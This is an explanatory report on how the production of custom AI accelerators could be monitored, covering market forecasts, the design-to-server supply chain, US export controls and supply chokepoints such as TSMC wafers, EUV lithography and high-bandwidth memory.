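# Monitoring the production of custom AI chips: foundries, chokepoints and the limits of control

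## What custom AI chips are and who watches their production

A custom AI accelerator is a chip that one company designs for its own artificial-intelligence work and pays a manufacturer to make. Google has the most mature programme, which produces its tensor processing unit (TPU), and Amazon, Meta and Microsoft also have programmes. The trade press usually calls these chips ASICs (application-specific integrated circuits). The other main kind of AI chip is the merchant GPU (graphics processing unit), which its maker sells to any buyer. Nvidia is by far the largest seller. Both kinds train AI models and run the finished models for users (inference). Measuring how much AI computing power the world produces, and who gets it, requires tracking both kinds, though merchant GPUs are easier to track.

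### The parts of an accelerator

An accelerator contains several dies, each a piece of silicon cut from a wafer, the round disc on which a factory prints many copies of a circuit at once. The logic die does the calculating. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside it and supply data fast enough to keep it working. The package holds the logic and memory close together and connects them to each other and to the rest of the server. A foundry is a company that makes chips to other companies' designs, and its factories are called fabs.

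According to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026), Microsoft's Maia 200 has more than 140 billion transistors and 216 gigabytes of HBM. Google's Ironwood, the seventh TPU generation, splits its logic across two dies, carries 192 gigabytes of HBM and performs 4,614 trillion eight-bit operations a second. Broadcom, which designs chips with its customers, has begun shipping a package with four compute dies, one input/output die and six HBM modules. A monitor who counted each die leaving the fab as an accelerator would overstate the output of Broadcom's design at least fourfold.

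A process node is a manufacturing generation, such as 7 nm, 5 nm or 3 nm. A smaller number means denser transistors, so designers can fit more arithmetic circuits into the same area, but the number no longer measures any particular feature of the chip. Meta's accelerators have followed the usual path to smaller nodes. The MTIA 100 uses 7 nm, the MTIA 200 uses 5 nm, and Meta has reportedly used 3 nm from the MTIA 300 onward.

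### Custom accelerators and merchant GPUs

The company that owns the design of a custom AI chip is usually its main user, whereas Nvidia makes its money by selling the GPUs it designs. The company decides what the chip should do, often with a design partner such as Broadcom, pays a foundry (usually TSMC of Taiwan) to make it, and installs the chips in its own data centres. If it offers them to outsiders, it mostly rents out time on them. Google, for example, charges $2.70 per chip-hour for its TPU v6e.

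Companies develop custom AI chips mainly to reduce costs. A company can design a chip for the few kinds of calculation it runs most, and having its own chip gives it leverage when it negotiates prices with Nvidia, as the Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon told Axios in *The AI chip rush is crowding the same narrow pipeline*. For these reasons, more companies are developing their own chips. OpenAI has unveiled its first inference chip with Broadcom, Anthropic is reportedly in talks with Samsung about one, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek is reportedly working on its own. Rasgon estimates that it takes three years to go from the start of a design to working silicon, and most companies with custom chips still buy Nvidia's as well.

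The distinction between the two kinds is becoming less clear. Google once reserved TPUs for its own use, but it increasingly sells them to outside clients such as Anthropic, as TrendForce noted in *Global AI Server Shipments Forecast to Grow Over 28% YoY in 2026* (2026). Anthropic committed in October 2025 to up to one million of them. Monitors can therefore infer from the label "custom" whose workloads a chip was designed for, but less reliably who will use it.

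### How large the custom share is

Market researchers agree that custom chips' share of the AI server market is growing, but disagree about how fast. TrendForce, a research firm in Taiwan, projected in January 2026 that servers with custom chips would make up 27.8% of the AI servers shipped that year, and servers with GPUs 69.7%. The Russian outlet ServerNews reported 2025 shares of 20.9% and 75.9% in its article *TrendForce*. TrendForce expected total AI server shipments to grow by 28.3%, so these shares imply growth of about 71% for servers with custom chips and 18% for GPU servers.

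Tom's Hardware printed the same 27.8% but gave different growth rates for 2026, with custom chips up 44.6% and merchant GPUs up 16.1%, and did not name the forecaster. Those rates are for chip shipments, whereas TrendForce's shares are of servers, and they may also come from an older forecast. The two sets of figures are inconsistent, so it is safer not to combine them. In August TrendForce raised its 2026 growth forecast for all AI servers to nearly 31%, as reported in Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* (2026).

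TrendForce expects shipments of custom AI chips (ASICs) to double in 2027 and to keep growing faster than GPU shipments into 2028, the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *集邦：明年AI ASIC出貨動能超越 GPU AI伺服器看增三成*. DIGITIMES, another Taiwanese research firm, forecasts total shipments of 15.8 million AI accelerators in 2026 and 26 million in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *輝達霸權拉警報！2027年AI加速器市占恐剩33% Google急追*. It expects ASICs to make up about 60% of the 2027 total, which would be the first year they outnumber GPUs. Counterpoint Research, in *AI Server Compute ASIC Shipments to Triple by 2027*, expects that to happen in 2028.

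In DIGITIMES's forecasts for 2027, whether Nvidia or Google leads depends on whether chips or servers are counted. Nvidia stays ahead in chips, with 33.1% of the total against roughly 31% for Google. *2027年全球AI伺服器出貨將達465萬台 Google TPU伺服器佔比將破4成 超越NVIDIA* (2026) puts Google ahead in servers, with its TPUs in more than 40% of 4.65 million machines.

The label "ASIC" also complicates these forecasts, because it describes a type of circuit and not a way of doing business. 聯合新聞網's *2027年高階AI加速器突破2500萬顆 ASIC出貨首超GPU* reports a slightly earlier DIGITIMES forecast in which ASICs account for 15.26 million of 25.95 million accelerators in 2027 and Nvidia for another 9.1 million, leaving about 1.6 million for everyone else. Huawei's expected 2.1 million chips do not fit into that remainder, so DIGITIMES must be counting at least some of them as ASICs, although Huawei sells its accelerators to other Chinese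 companies. Taking all of Huawei's chips out of the ASIC count lowers the ASIC share from 59% to about 51%. The share of chips that are custom in the strict sense is therefore probably nearer half, which is still far too large to leave out of a count.

### Why custom chips are harder to watch

Merchant GPUs come with public specifications because sellers such as Nvidia have to tell buyers what they are getting. A company that makes custom accelerators for its own use can keep their specifications private, although Google, Amazon and Meta have chosen to publish performance figures for some of their chips. Their public counts are rough. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, spoke of "more than 1 million" Trainium processors in December 2025, while Meta's deployment runs to "hundreds of thousands" of chips. There may also be no sale to observe, because chips that go straight from the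 packaging plant to their owner's data centre pass through no distributor and have no market price.

The foundry is better placed than any outsider to monitor what it produces, but its information is also incomplete. The customer sends it a layout, which specifies the shapes to print on each layer of silicon. The layout does not show what the buyer will do with the chip, and it is a poor guide even to performance. In *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency, explained that contracts may forbid a foundry to analyse a customer's confidential design file. Even when analysis is allowed, the foundry can struggle to work out how the finished chip will perform. If a different company does the packaging, a customer can order a modest-looking die and have it built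 into a product that exceeds the legal limits. BIS added that customers who want to evade the controls may misstate what their chips can do, and that it had observed persistent attempts to get around its rules through intermediaries and shell companies.

### Three monitors and three questions

Three kinds of monitor could track this production: foundries, export authorities and international inspectors. A foundry knows how many wafers it has processed and who paid for them. An export authority such as BIS has less direct information. It sees what companies must report and what they ask permission to ship, but it can demand answers and punish false ones. Inspectors could visit fabs under an agreement between states, but no such agreement covers AI chips today, so what they could see and count has only been proposed.

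Everyone who monitors production needs to know how many chips a fab has made, for whom, and where the chips are now. The foundry has good information about the number of chips, at least those made from its own wafers. It knows less about the customer, since the company that places the order may be acting for someone else. It may know very little about where the dies are once they leave the building.

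Even merchant GPUs are hard to locate. Nvidia's accounts attribute 2.2% of its revenue to customers in China. A DIGITIMES analyst estimated, according to 聯合新聞網, that China really accounts for 15 to 25% of Nvidia's data-centre business, counting smuggled chips, Chinese companies' own data centres abroad, and computing power they rent from foreign data centres. This is one analyst's rough estimate, and the two percentages have different bases, but even its low end is about seven times the published figure.

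Renting also means that a chip's location may not reveal its user, since a server in Malaysia can work for a company in Shanghai. BIS responded with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that controlled chips will go into a data centre that provides computing power above a set threshold to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in Macau or Country Group D:5. That group covers the countries under a United States arms embargo, including China.

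### Why United States law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

A chip that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes for a customer in Asia may never enter the United States, but American export law can still apply to it through the foreign direct product rule. This rule extends the Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces, to foreign goods produced with American technology. A foreign-made chip meets the rule's technical test if it is the direct product of certain technology or software subject to those regulations, or if it comes from a plant, or a major component of a plant, that is itself the direct product of such technology or software. BIS maintains that producing advanced chips requires American technology, software and tools. If that is right, chips from practically every leading fab in the world meet the second condition.

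The rule has several versions, each with different conditions on where the product is going or who is involved. The version for advanced computing chips covers every destination. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept that scope in November 2026, although it repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, the January 2025 framework for licensing AI chips worldwide.

BIS may require a licence for a shipment that comes under the regulations, depending on the chip, the destination and the parties. Since 19 November 2026, advanced AI chips have required a licence for destinations including the countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, plus Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. In those five named countries, qualifying recipients headquartered in the United States are excluded from the requirement. Foundries face further conditions that depend on who designed the chip. These controls depend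 on the use of American technology, so the foreign direct product rule would not cover a fab that used none.

The public Entity List names foreign companies, institutes and people whose activities the United States government considers contrary to its national security or foreign policy. Anyone supplying a listed party with items covered by the regulations needs a licence, to the extent that the party's entry specifies. For some parties, BIS also applies a special version of the foreign direct product rule, which extends the licence requirement to certain foreign-made goods. It did this in October 2023 for 13 Chinese entities involved in developing advanced computing chips, partly so that foundries would know they needed a licence without first having to determine how powerful such a customer's chip was. In January 2025, BIS added 16 more entities in a rule aimed at the foundry supply chain,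 14 of them listed under China and two under Singapore.

Controls that apply only to named companies encourage those companies to order under other names. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its controls to certain affiliates of listed companies. It then suspended the extension from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026, with the possibility of prolonging the suspension (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). A foundry that receives an order from a listed company's subsidiary therefore has to check whether the extension is in force at the time.

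### The reasons BIS gives

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justifies the controls mainly on military grounds. In its January 2025 rule, it argued that China wants advanced chips and supercomputers in order to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. According to BIS, advanced AI models can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, autonomous weapons and advanced conventional weapons. They can also make military decisions faster and more accurate and help with planning and logistics. BIS concludes that advanced chips are necessary for these uses because the models need a great deal of processing power. It also cites concerns about surveillance and the repression of people abroad, as well as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which directs it to control items that could serve threatening military programmes.

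The November 2026 rule has a related purpose. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, quotes text about foreign actors who use computing power "based on U.S. technology" to threaten national security and foreign policy interests. In its press statement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS said the aim was to stop companies from getting around the existing restrictions by renting computing power in third countries.

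These are the agency's own reasons, but outside observers describe the policy more broadly. Morrison Foerster describes it as an effort to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can obtain for frontier AI "for military and civilian purposes", as part of both an economic and a military contest. The narrower and broader aims are hard to separate in practice, because an accelerator that trains a commercial chatbot could also train a model for an army. Neither BIS nor the foundry can tell from a chip what it will be used for, which helps to explain why BIS's main thresholds concern performance.

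## The steps from chip specification to finished accelerator

A custom accelerator goes through about a dozen steps, shared among several companies, between a list of requirements and a working server. SEMI, an industry association for chip manufacturing, notes that even a single chip may involve design teams in several countries, software suppliers, licensors of ready-made circuits, mask makers, foundries, packaging and test houses, and distributors. It adds that no company can see the whole chain. A monitor therefore has to piece together a chip's history from records that different firms keep, mostly for billing and quality control.

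### From specification to tape-out

The customer starts with the architecture, deciding which calculations the chip should do fastest, how much memory it needs and how thousands of chips will exchange data. For example, Google sized the on-chip memory of its TPU 8i to hold the working data that reasoning models build up as they answer, according to *Our eighth generation TPUs* by Vahdat, its chief technologist for AI infrastructure. A monitor would learn more from the architecture document than from most later records, because it states the chip's purpose and intended performance, but the document usually stays with the customer and its design partner.

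Engineers then write the logic design in a hardware description language, which is code that specifies what each circuit does at every tick of the chip's clock. They simulate the design at length, since a mistake that reaches the manufactured chip takes months to fix. Late changes also cause delays. According to Tom's Hardware, Microsoft's Maia 200 ran about six months late, partly because OpenAI asked for design changes that made the simulations unstable.

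Companies that design accelerators license blocks that many chips need, such as processor cores, memory controllers and high-speed links, instead of designing every part themselves. In *MediaTek is shifting from smartphone chips toward a billion-dollar bet on AI*, Jacobs describes one such link, MediaTek's SerDes (serializer/deserializer), which turns parallel data into a serial stream for transmission and back again at the other end. The current version carries 112 gigabits a second. Licensors usually adapt a block like this to one process node, so a licence for a 3 nm link shows that the buyer is planning a 3 nm chip, but not what the chip is for.

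Electronic design automation (EDA) software, which comes mainly from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, translates a chip's design code into logic gates and checks the result. Its licence logs can show who ran which tool and when.

During physical layout, engineers decide where every transistor and wire will go. They need the foundry's process design kit, a confidential set of rules and models for the chosen node, so the foundry usually learns of a project many months before it receives the design. The handover of the finished design files is called tape-out, and the foundry holds the layout from then on.

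### From masks to servers

A mask is a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip, and an advanced chip needs dozens of them. The foundry or a specialist mask shop makes the set from the tape-out files. An order for masks links a particular design to a particular fab, but one set can print thousands of wafers.

The fab first runs a small batch of test wafers. Each wafer goes through many hundreds of operations over several months, and engineers then check whether the chip works. If it does not, they correct the design, replace some or all of the masks and run another batch. A chip that passes every test may still not be widely used. Tom's Hardware reports that Microsoft's first Maia, built on a 5 nm process, never powered production AI services at scale.

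For volume production, the foundry starts wafers in lots, typically of 25, and tracks each lot through the fab. After fabrication, fine probes touch every die on each wafer, and a tester records which ones work. This map of good dies is the basis for any estimate of output.

Advanced packaging comes next. TSMC's version, CoWoS, mounts the logic dies and the HBM side by side on a connecting layer. Outsourced assembly and test companies (OSATs) and Intel also do advanced packaging. James (2026), in *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs*, reported that Google had reserved Intel's lines for more than 3 million chips in 2028. If TSMC makes the logic dies for those chips, its records will end with a shipment of wafers or dies to another manufacturer.

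In final test, the complete accelerator runs with its memory attached for the first time. The test data measure the chip's actual speed, so they are better evidence of performance than the layout. Contract manufacturers then mount the accelerators on boards, add host processors, networking and cooling, and ship servers or whole racks.

### Time, cost and records

Foundries and design-services companies keep most of their prices confidential and publish few production times, so the figures below are rules of thumb for a large accelerator at about 3 nm. A real project could differ from them by a factor of two. The design steps overlap in time.

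| Step | Who usually does it | Rough time | Rough cost | Record it leaves | What the record does not reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Customer | 6–12 months | Tens of millions of dollars | Specification, performance models | Whether anyone will build the chip |
| Logic design | Customer, often with a design-services company | 12–18 months | $100 million or more | Design code, simulation results | How many chips the customer will order |
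| Licensed blocks | Specialist licensors, design-services companies | Weeks to months | Millions to tens of millions | Contracts, delivery and licence logs | What the rest of the chip does |
| Design software | EDA companies supply it; designers run it | Throughout the design | Tens of millions | Licence logs | Which chip the engineers were designing |
| Physical layout | Design-services company or customer | 6–12 months | Tens of millions | Layout files, access to the foundry's design kit | The chip's eventual user |
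| Tape-out | Account holder, to the foundry | Days to weeks | Small in itself | Dated file transfer, order form | Who stands behind the account holder |
| Masks | Foundry or mask shop | 1–2 months | Tens of millions per set | Mask order, mask identification numbers | How many wafers the masks will print |
| Test wafers | Foundry | 3–5 months per batch | About $500,000 per lot of 25 | Wafer starts, lot history | Whether the design will reach volume |
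| Volume wafers | Foundry | 3–5 months per batch | About $20,000 per wafer | Wafer starts, lot histories, invoices | How many dies work |
| Wafer test | Foundry or OSAT | Days to weeks | Small share of the chip's cost | Map of good dies, test program | Which package each die will enter |
| Packaging with HBM | Foundry, Intel or OSAT | 1–3 months | Thousands of dollars per accelerator, mostly for HBM | Dies and HBM used, assembly lots | Who will receive the accelerator |
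| Final test | Packaging company or test house | Days to weeks | Small share of the chip's cost | Serial numbers, measured speed | Where the accelerator goes next |
| Board and server assembly | Contract manufacturer | Weeks | Thousands of dollars per accelerator | Parts lists, shipping papers | Who will use the server remotely |

The design steps in the table fit Rasgon's three-year estimate in Axios. Companies that want new chips more often than that have to develop several at once. Meta plans a new generation roughly every six months, so at three years per design it would have about six in progress at any time. A monitor who learned of one of those projects could not assume it would reach volume production.

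Tape-out is a more useful warning. The masks, test wafers, volume wafers and packaging that follow take about 8 to 15 months in total if the first silicon works, and longer if it does not. A customer can shorten the wait by starting volume wafers before the tests are finished, but risks having to scrap all of those wafers.

The fixed costs also make monitoring easier. Suppose a design costs $500 million before volume production begins. That adds $500 to the cost of each accelerator in a run of a million, but $50,000 to each in a run of 10,000. A commercial buyer would rarely find the smaller run worthwhile, so designs for large AI accelerators at the newest nodes should be few enough for a foundry to examine one by one. A government that wants chips for military use might accept the higher price, so an unusually small order for an expensive design would be a reason to ask questions.

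### Design-services companies

The customer generally keeps control of the architecture and hires a design-services company to turn it into a design a foundry can manufacture. How much of the work it hands over varies. Amazon's own chip-design company, Annapurna Labs, develops its Trainium processors, but Amazon still works with Marvell. Broadcom handles every step from architecture to packaging, according to UDN's *AI 晶片新戰局！ASIC 成長加速、博通穩坐龍頭*, and sells its work as a design service or as a turnkey product.

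Under the turnkey model, Broadcom deals with the suppliers and the customer receives finished chips. ServerNews' *Заказы Google помогут MediaTek резко усилить позиции на рынке ИИ ASIC*, citing Counterpoint Research, reports that Broadcom buys the HBM itself and marks it up by 15–20%. Counterpoint sees this markup as the main reason Google brought in MediaTek for part of its newest TPU generation and began buying memory for those chips directly.

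Design-services companies often seem to hold the foundry account as well. Jacobs reports that both Broadcom and MediaTek increased their wafer starts at TSMC to meet Google's targets. Tom's Hardware's breakdown of TSMC's CoWoS capacity by customer lists Broadcom at about 15%, or some 150,000 wafers, and gives no separate figure for Google. Liu (2026), in *MediaTek, Marvell, Broadcom battle for ASIC supply through 2028*, describes the three companies as competing for wafers, packaging, substrates and HBM as well as for design contracts. These reports are hard to explain if Google and the other chip owners were placing all the orders themselves, though they don't identify the buyer on any particular purchase order.

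Estimates of the companies' market shares differ widely:

- Tom's Hardware put Broadcom and Marvell together at roughly 95% of the co-design market in May 2026.
- UDN gives Broadcom 60–70% of the custom AI chip market.
- Philpot and San Miguel, in *The AI ASIC Market, Part 2*, give Broadcom about 70% and, citing Bloomberg Intelligence, Marvell 20–25%.
- Counterpoint Research forecast in January 2026 that Broadcom would have 60% in 2027 and Marvell only 8%.
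- MediaTek is aiming for 15–20% in 2027, according to Liu (2026), in *MediaTek widens ASIC services as market share surges*. Counterpoint's later forecast, as ServerNews relays it, has MediaTek reaching as much as 26% in 2028 and taking second place.

The figures cover different years and probably measure different things. Counterpoint's seem to be based on shipments, while the 95% figure has no stated method. MediaTek's figure for 2027 is a company target, so it deserves less weight than an outside forecast. Every estimate that lists Broadcom separately gives it a share of at least 60%, and the estimates differ mainly on who comes second. An export authority that could read Broadcom's order book would therefore learn who had commissioned most of the world's custom accelerators.

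### The extra party between foundry and user

If Broadcom places the order, it is the foundry's customer, and the foundry depends on it to say whose chip it is. This matters because an export authority would regard some of the companies behind Broadcom's orders very differently from others. Tom's Hardware lists Google, OpenAI, Meta, Fujitsu and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, among Broadcom's confirmed customers for custom accelerators. Philpot and San Miguel's list includes Anthropic and Apple but not Fujitsu or ByteDance. Broadcom can identify the company behind a given wafer order, but an outsider cannot do so from these lists.

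Even knowing who owns a chip may not reveal who uses it. Toyo Keizai's *半導体大手ブロードコム決算に見る｢AI計算資源｣の主役交代* reported that Broadcom shipped large numbers of Google's Ironwood TPUs to both Google and Anthropic in the quarter from May to July 2026. So two wafers of the same design, made for the same account, could end up with different companies.

Financing can add more parties. According to The Daily Upside's *Broadcom Emerges as Anthropic IPO’s Big Winner*, Anthropic disclosed five-year equipment leases with Broadcom worth $161 billion in its stock-market filing. The article also described banks helping to finance a $63 billion chip sale between the two companies. For such equipment, the designer of the architecture, the supplier, the legal owner and the user may all be different firms. These arrangements are public and apparently lawful, but a company that wanted to hide the real user could build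 a similar chain from less conspicuous firms.

### An example: Google's eighth-generation TPU

Google announced two chips on 22 April 2026, the TPU 8t for training models and the TPU 8i for running them. They belong to the same generation, but the work was divided differently for each, which shows how much the paper trail can vary even for one owner.

Google settled the architecture first. Vahdat says the company foresaw rising demand for inference several years ago, later decided to make a separate chip for it, and designed both chips with its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. ServerNews reports that Google designs the 8t's compute die and MediaTek supplies the input/output die, which handles traffic in and out of the chip. Broadcom supplies the 8i. Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks* states that MediaTek joined the eighth-generation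 programme in December 2025, ending Broadcom's exclusive role. But Jacobs says MediaTek was already helping with the previous generation, Ironwood. December 2025 is also very late to start work on a chip due in volume production a year later, so it is more likely to be when the arrangement became known.

Companies rarely announce tape-outs or mask orders, but a monitor can estimate their dates from later shipments. Toyo Keizai reports that Broadcom began volume shipments of the 8i to Google between May and July 2026. If the tape-out came 8 to 15 months earlier, it took place between early and late 2025, months before the public announcement.

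TSMC makes Google's TPU 8t and TPU 8i on its 3 nm family of processes. The 8t carries 216 gigabytes of HBM, and the 8i carries 288. Google buys the memory for the 8t, while Broadcom would buy it for the 8i under its turnkey model. A monitor who tried to count TPUs from HBM purchases would therefore need both companies' purchase records. Counterpoint expects a successor to the 8t to use Intel's EMIB-T packaging technology, with mass production no earlier than the end of 2027.

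At the server stage, Google puts four 8i chips on each board, links eight boards into a group of 32 chips, and joins 36 groups into a pod. That makes 1,152 chips, but Tom's Hardware says a pod has at most 1,024 active ones, so a count based on the pod's layout would be 12.5% too high. The 8t goes into clusters of 9,600. Google has since complicated the count further with two new chips. Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* describes an 8i Max with two chips in one package and an 8tx that works with AMD host processors instead of Google's own.

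Some TPUs will then serve outside customers. Vahdat names the trading firm Citadel Securities as a TPU user. Reuters' *Broadcom signs long-term deal to develop Google’s custom AI chips* (2026) reported that Broadcom had agreed to give Anthropic access to about 3.5 gigawatts of computing capacity based on Google's processors from 2027. Broadcom will also develop and supply future TPUs for Google until 2031, but it will share the work. *Google's TPU v10 turns multi-vendor, deepening MediaTek's ASIC role* (Liu, 2026) reports that Google is still adding TPU partners, so even more companies could hold records of later generations.

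### Diversion and tampering

Monitors of chip production mostly worry about diversion, in which a chip reaches the wrong user. Tampering is a separate problem, in which someone alters a chip or its design so that the chip does something its owner did not intend. SEMI describes one form, the hardware Trojan, as a malicious modification, such as hidden logic, that an attacker inserts during design or manufacture. Diversion and tampering can each occur without the other, and they are detected differently. Order histories and shipping papers help to expose diversion, while detecting tampering calls for comparing the finished silicon with the approved design.

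On 25 August 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) published a catalogue of tampering threats to custom chips, sorted into 18 categories. *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*, from Intelligence Community News, names four of them: design requirements, IT systems, design software and licensed blocks from third parties. A report accompanying the catalogue recommends countermeasures. According to Rambus, a company that licenses chip designs, the threats in that report extend through layout, tape-out, wafer manufacturing, test and packaging to delivery and user documentation. An attacker could therefore interfere at almost every step in the table above.

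The NSA rates each threat by the access, technology and money an attacker would need, the value of the effect, and how reliably they could aim the attack. Jamison (2026), in *NSA Issues New Guidance to Address ASIC Security Threats*, explains that aiming means choosing the target, effect and timing. The ratings help a defence programme decide which steps to protect most.

The guidance is less useful for monitoring AI accelerators. The NSA wrote it for defence systems, and Rambus notes that it deals mainly with packages containing a single die. Its primary scope therefore excludes multi-chip modules and 3D packaging, and so most large accelerators. The guidance also generally treats confidentiality as a separate security matter, although a thief who copied a design file could have unaltered chips made from it elsewhere. The same gap applies to a fab that secretly made more wafers than its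 customer ordered. The extra chips would match the approved design exactly, so only comparing wafer starts, good dies and deliveries could expose them.

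## Where production capacity concentrates

A fab that secretly made extra logic wafers would still need high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging to turn them into accelerators, and only a handful of companies supply either. Production steps like these, which few firms can perform and nobody can replace quickly, are called chokepoints, and proposals for monitoring AI chips tend to depend on them. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a halt to the most advanced AI development, and its method of tracking new chips relies on the concentrated supply chain.

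### A test for chokepoints

Four questions help to decide how useful a production step is to a monitor:

- How many suppliers could fill an order today? Only companies that can meet the specification of a current accelerator count, which is usually far fewer than the number in the market.
- How long would a newcomer need to build a substitute, from the decision to volume production?
- Can an outsider count the output? This is easiest when the product is large, expensive and rare, or when the maker publishes its sales.
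- Which government has jurisdiction? A plant is subject to the law of the country it stands in, but the owner's home country and the countries that supply its technology may also have a say.

Chip production depends most on steps that have few suppliers and whose suppliers would take a long time to replace. To make use of that dependence, a monitor also needs jurisdiction over the suppliers and a way to count chips from what happens at that step. Design software, for instance, has very few suppliers, but nobody can work out from software sales how many chips a fab has made.

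The consultancy Deloitte predicted that companies would spend at least $30 billion in 2026 on lithography machines, etching equipment, packaging tools and design software exposed to trade barriers. It put the market for the AI chips that depend on them much higher, at about $300 billion.

### Leading-edge logic wafers

TSMC makes most of the world's advanced logic dies. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) put its share of foundry revenue at 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for China's SMIC. Counterpoint Research's *global semiconductor foundry market share* gives TSMC 73% of what it calls the pure-foundry market in the same quarter.

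These shares understate TSMC's lead in AI chips because they include older processes that foundries use for cheap components. In its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC attributed 77% of its wafer revenue to processes of 7 nm and below. That is as much as $31 billion, compared with $3.26 billion for Samsung's entire foundry business.

Revenue shares also leave out chips that companies make for themselves. Intel, which mainly manufactures its own processors, doesn't appear in TrendForce's top ten, yet it can make very advanced chips. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), Intel and Samsung brought 2 nm devices to market in the first quarter of 2026, ahead of TSMC. Three companies have the technology, but only TSMC makes leading-edge chips for outside customers on a very large scale.

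C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, told analysts in July that it takes more than five years to develop a process and a product, prepare the capacity and reach high volume. For A14, TSMC's next major process after 2 nm, he said five to seven years. TSMC's record supports him, though he has an obvious interest in making customers think switching is hard. The company announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020 and started production there in late 2024, using a process it was already running in Taiwan.

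Outsiders can follow TSMC's output only roughly. The company publishes its revenue by node every quarter, and Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* reports that the 2 nm share rose from 3% in the second quarter of 2026 to 8% in the third. Since total sales also grew, 2 nm revenue roughly tripled, from about $1.2 billion to $3.7 billion. Outsiders can't tell from these figures how many wafers TSMC made or for whom, and they can mistake higher prices for higher output. Past capacity at a node is also an unreliable guide to current capacity, because TSMC is converting 5 nm tools to 3 nm production and shifting production among its 7, 5 and 3 nm lines.

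TSMC itself has a much better view, including of what happens beyond the fab. Wei said the company checks the progress of its customers' AI data centres, including the buildings, their location and the racks, to make sure its chips won't sit in storage. It does this because customers' combined forecasts overstate demand. The same information would help an export authority, although knowing that the racks are ready would not show who will rent time on them.

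Most of TSMC's advanced fabs are in Taiwan, so Taiwan has the most direct jurisdiction over them. The United States also applies its export controls to these fabs through the foreign direct product rule. Taiwan does not yet treat unauthorised exports of AI chips to China as a crime, so a foundry there faces stricter rules from Washington than from its own government. Asianet Newsable reported in October 2026 that the economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, planned to make such exports criminal under Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act by adding advanced chips and AI servers to the list of controlled goods, but he gave no date.

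### EUV lithography

Lithography machines use light to print a chip's circuit patterns onto the wafer. The most advanced ones use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML of the Netherlands sells them. TSMC, Samsung and Intel depend on ASML for their newest nodes.

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography is the only step in chip production with a single supplier worldwide, ASML, and no supplier at any other step would take longer to replace. ASML and its partners needed about two decades to turn EUV from a research project into a production tool. A rival would have to reproduce the light source and the mirrors as well as the machine. ASML buys the mirrors from Zeiss, a German company that also has no real competitor.

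EUV machines are also easy to count. Each is about the size of a bus, and ASML, which has sold roughly 40 to 55 a year since 2021, reports unit sales to investors. The number of machines is therefore a good upper limit on the world's leading-edge capacity. But it is a poor measure of recent production, because a machine works for many years and may be idle, under repair or printing phone chips. The limit will also rise. An analyst on TSMC's July call said ASML had just announced an expansion of EUV capacity for 2028, and asked whether TSMC's competitors might take the extra machines.

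The Netherlands has jurisdiction over ASML's exports. The United States makes no EUV machines, but, as Deloitte explains, it influences who can buy them by coordinating restrictions with its allies. Fabs can still produce 7 nm chips with the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines by printing a layer in several passes, which is slower and more expensive. ASML's monopoly on EUV machines therefore limits who can make today's best accelerators, but some usable ones can be made without EUV.

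### High-bandwidth memory

SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the world's leading accelerators. By most estimates, SK Hynix had more than half the market in 2025. The ranking may have changed since, because all three have been moving to a new generation, HBM4, and each generation gives customers a reason to test suppliers again.

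Memory makers can't start producing high-bandwidth memory (HBM) quickly. They have to make very good memory dies, thin them, stack eight or more and connect them vertically. One bad die can spoil a stack. Samsung had decades of experience with memory, but still took well over a year to get one version of its HBM3E through Nvidia's tests. A company starting without a modern memory fab would need far longer.

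HBM and other kinds of memory have been scarce in 2026. TrendForce described memory shortages as widespread in the second quarter. Wei told analysts he envied a memory company's gross margin of 86%, compared with 67.7% at TSMC. He was partly joking and didn't name the company, but a margin that high is hard to explain without a shortage.

HBM is useful to a monitor because almost all of it goes into AI accelerators and similar processors. If memory makers disclosed how many stacks they shipped and to whom, a monitor could compare those figures with the foundry's count. They usually publish revenue instead, so an outsider has to guess at prices and stack sizes. HBM production also partly overlaps with foundry production, because each HBM4 stack sits on a logic die, called the base die, that controls it. TrendForce lists these base dies among Samsung's new advanced foundry orders, and TSMC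 makes them for SK Hynix.

South Korea has jurisdiction over most HBM production. The United States has jurisdiction over Micron, although Micron makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan.

### Advanced packaging

TSMC is also the largest supplier of advanced packaging, through its CoWoS process. Tom's Hardware put Broadcom's share of CoWoS capacity at 15%, or about 150,000 wafers, which implies a total of around one million wafers a year. These wafers carry the connecting layers on which dies and memory sit, so they are not logic wafers. Intel and outsourced assembly and test companies such as ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States provide most of the alternatives.

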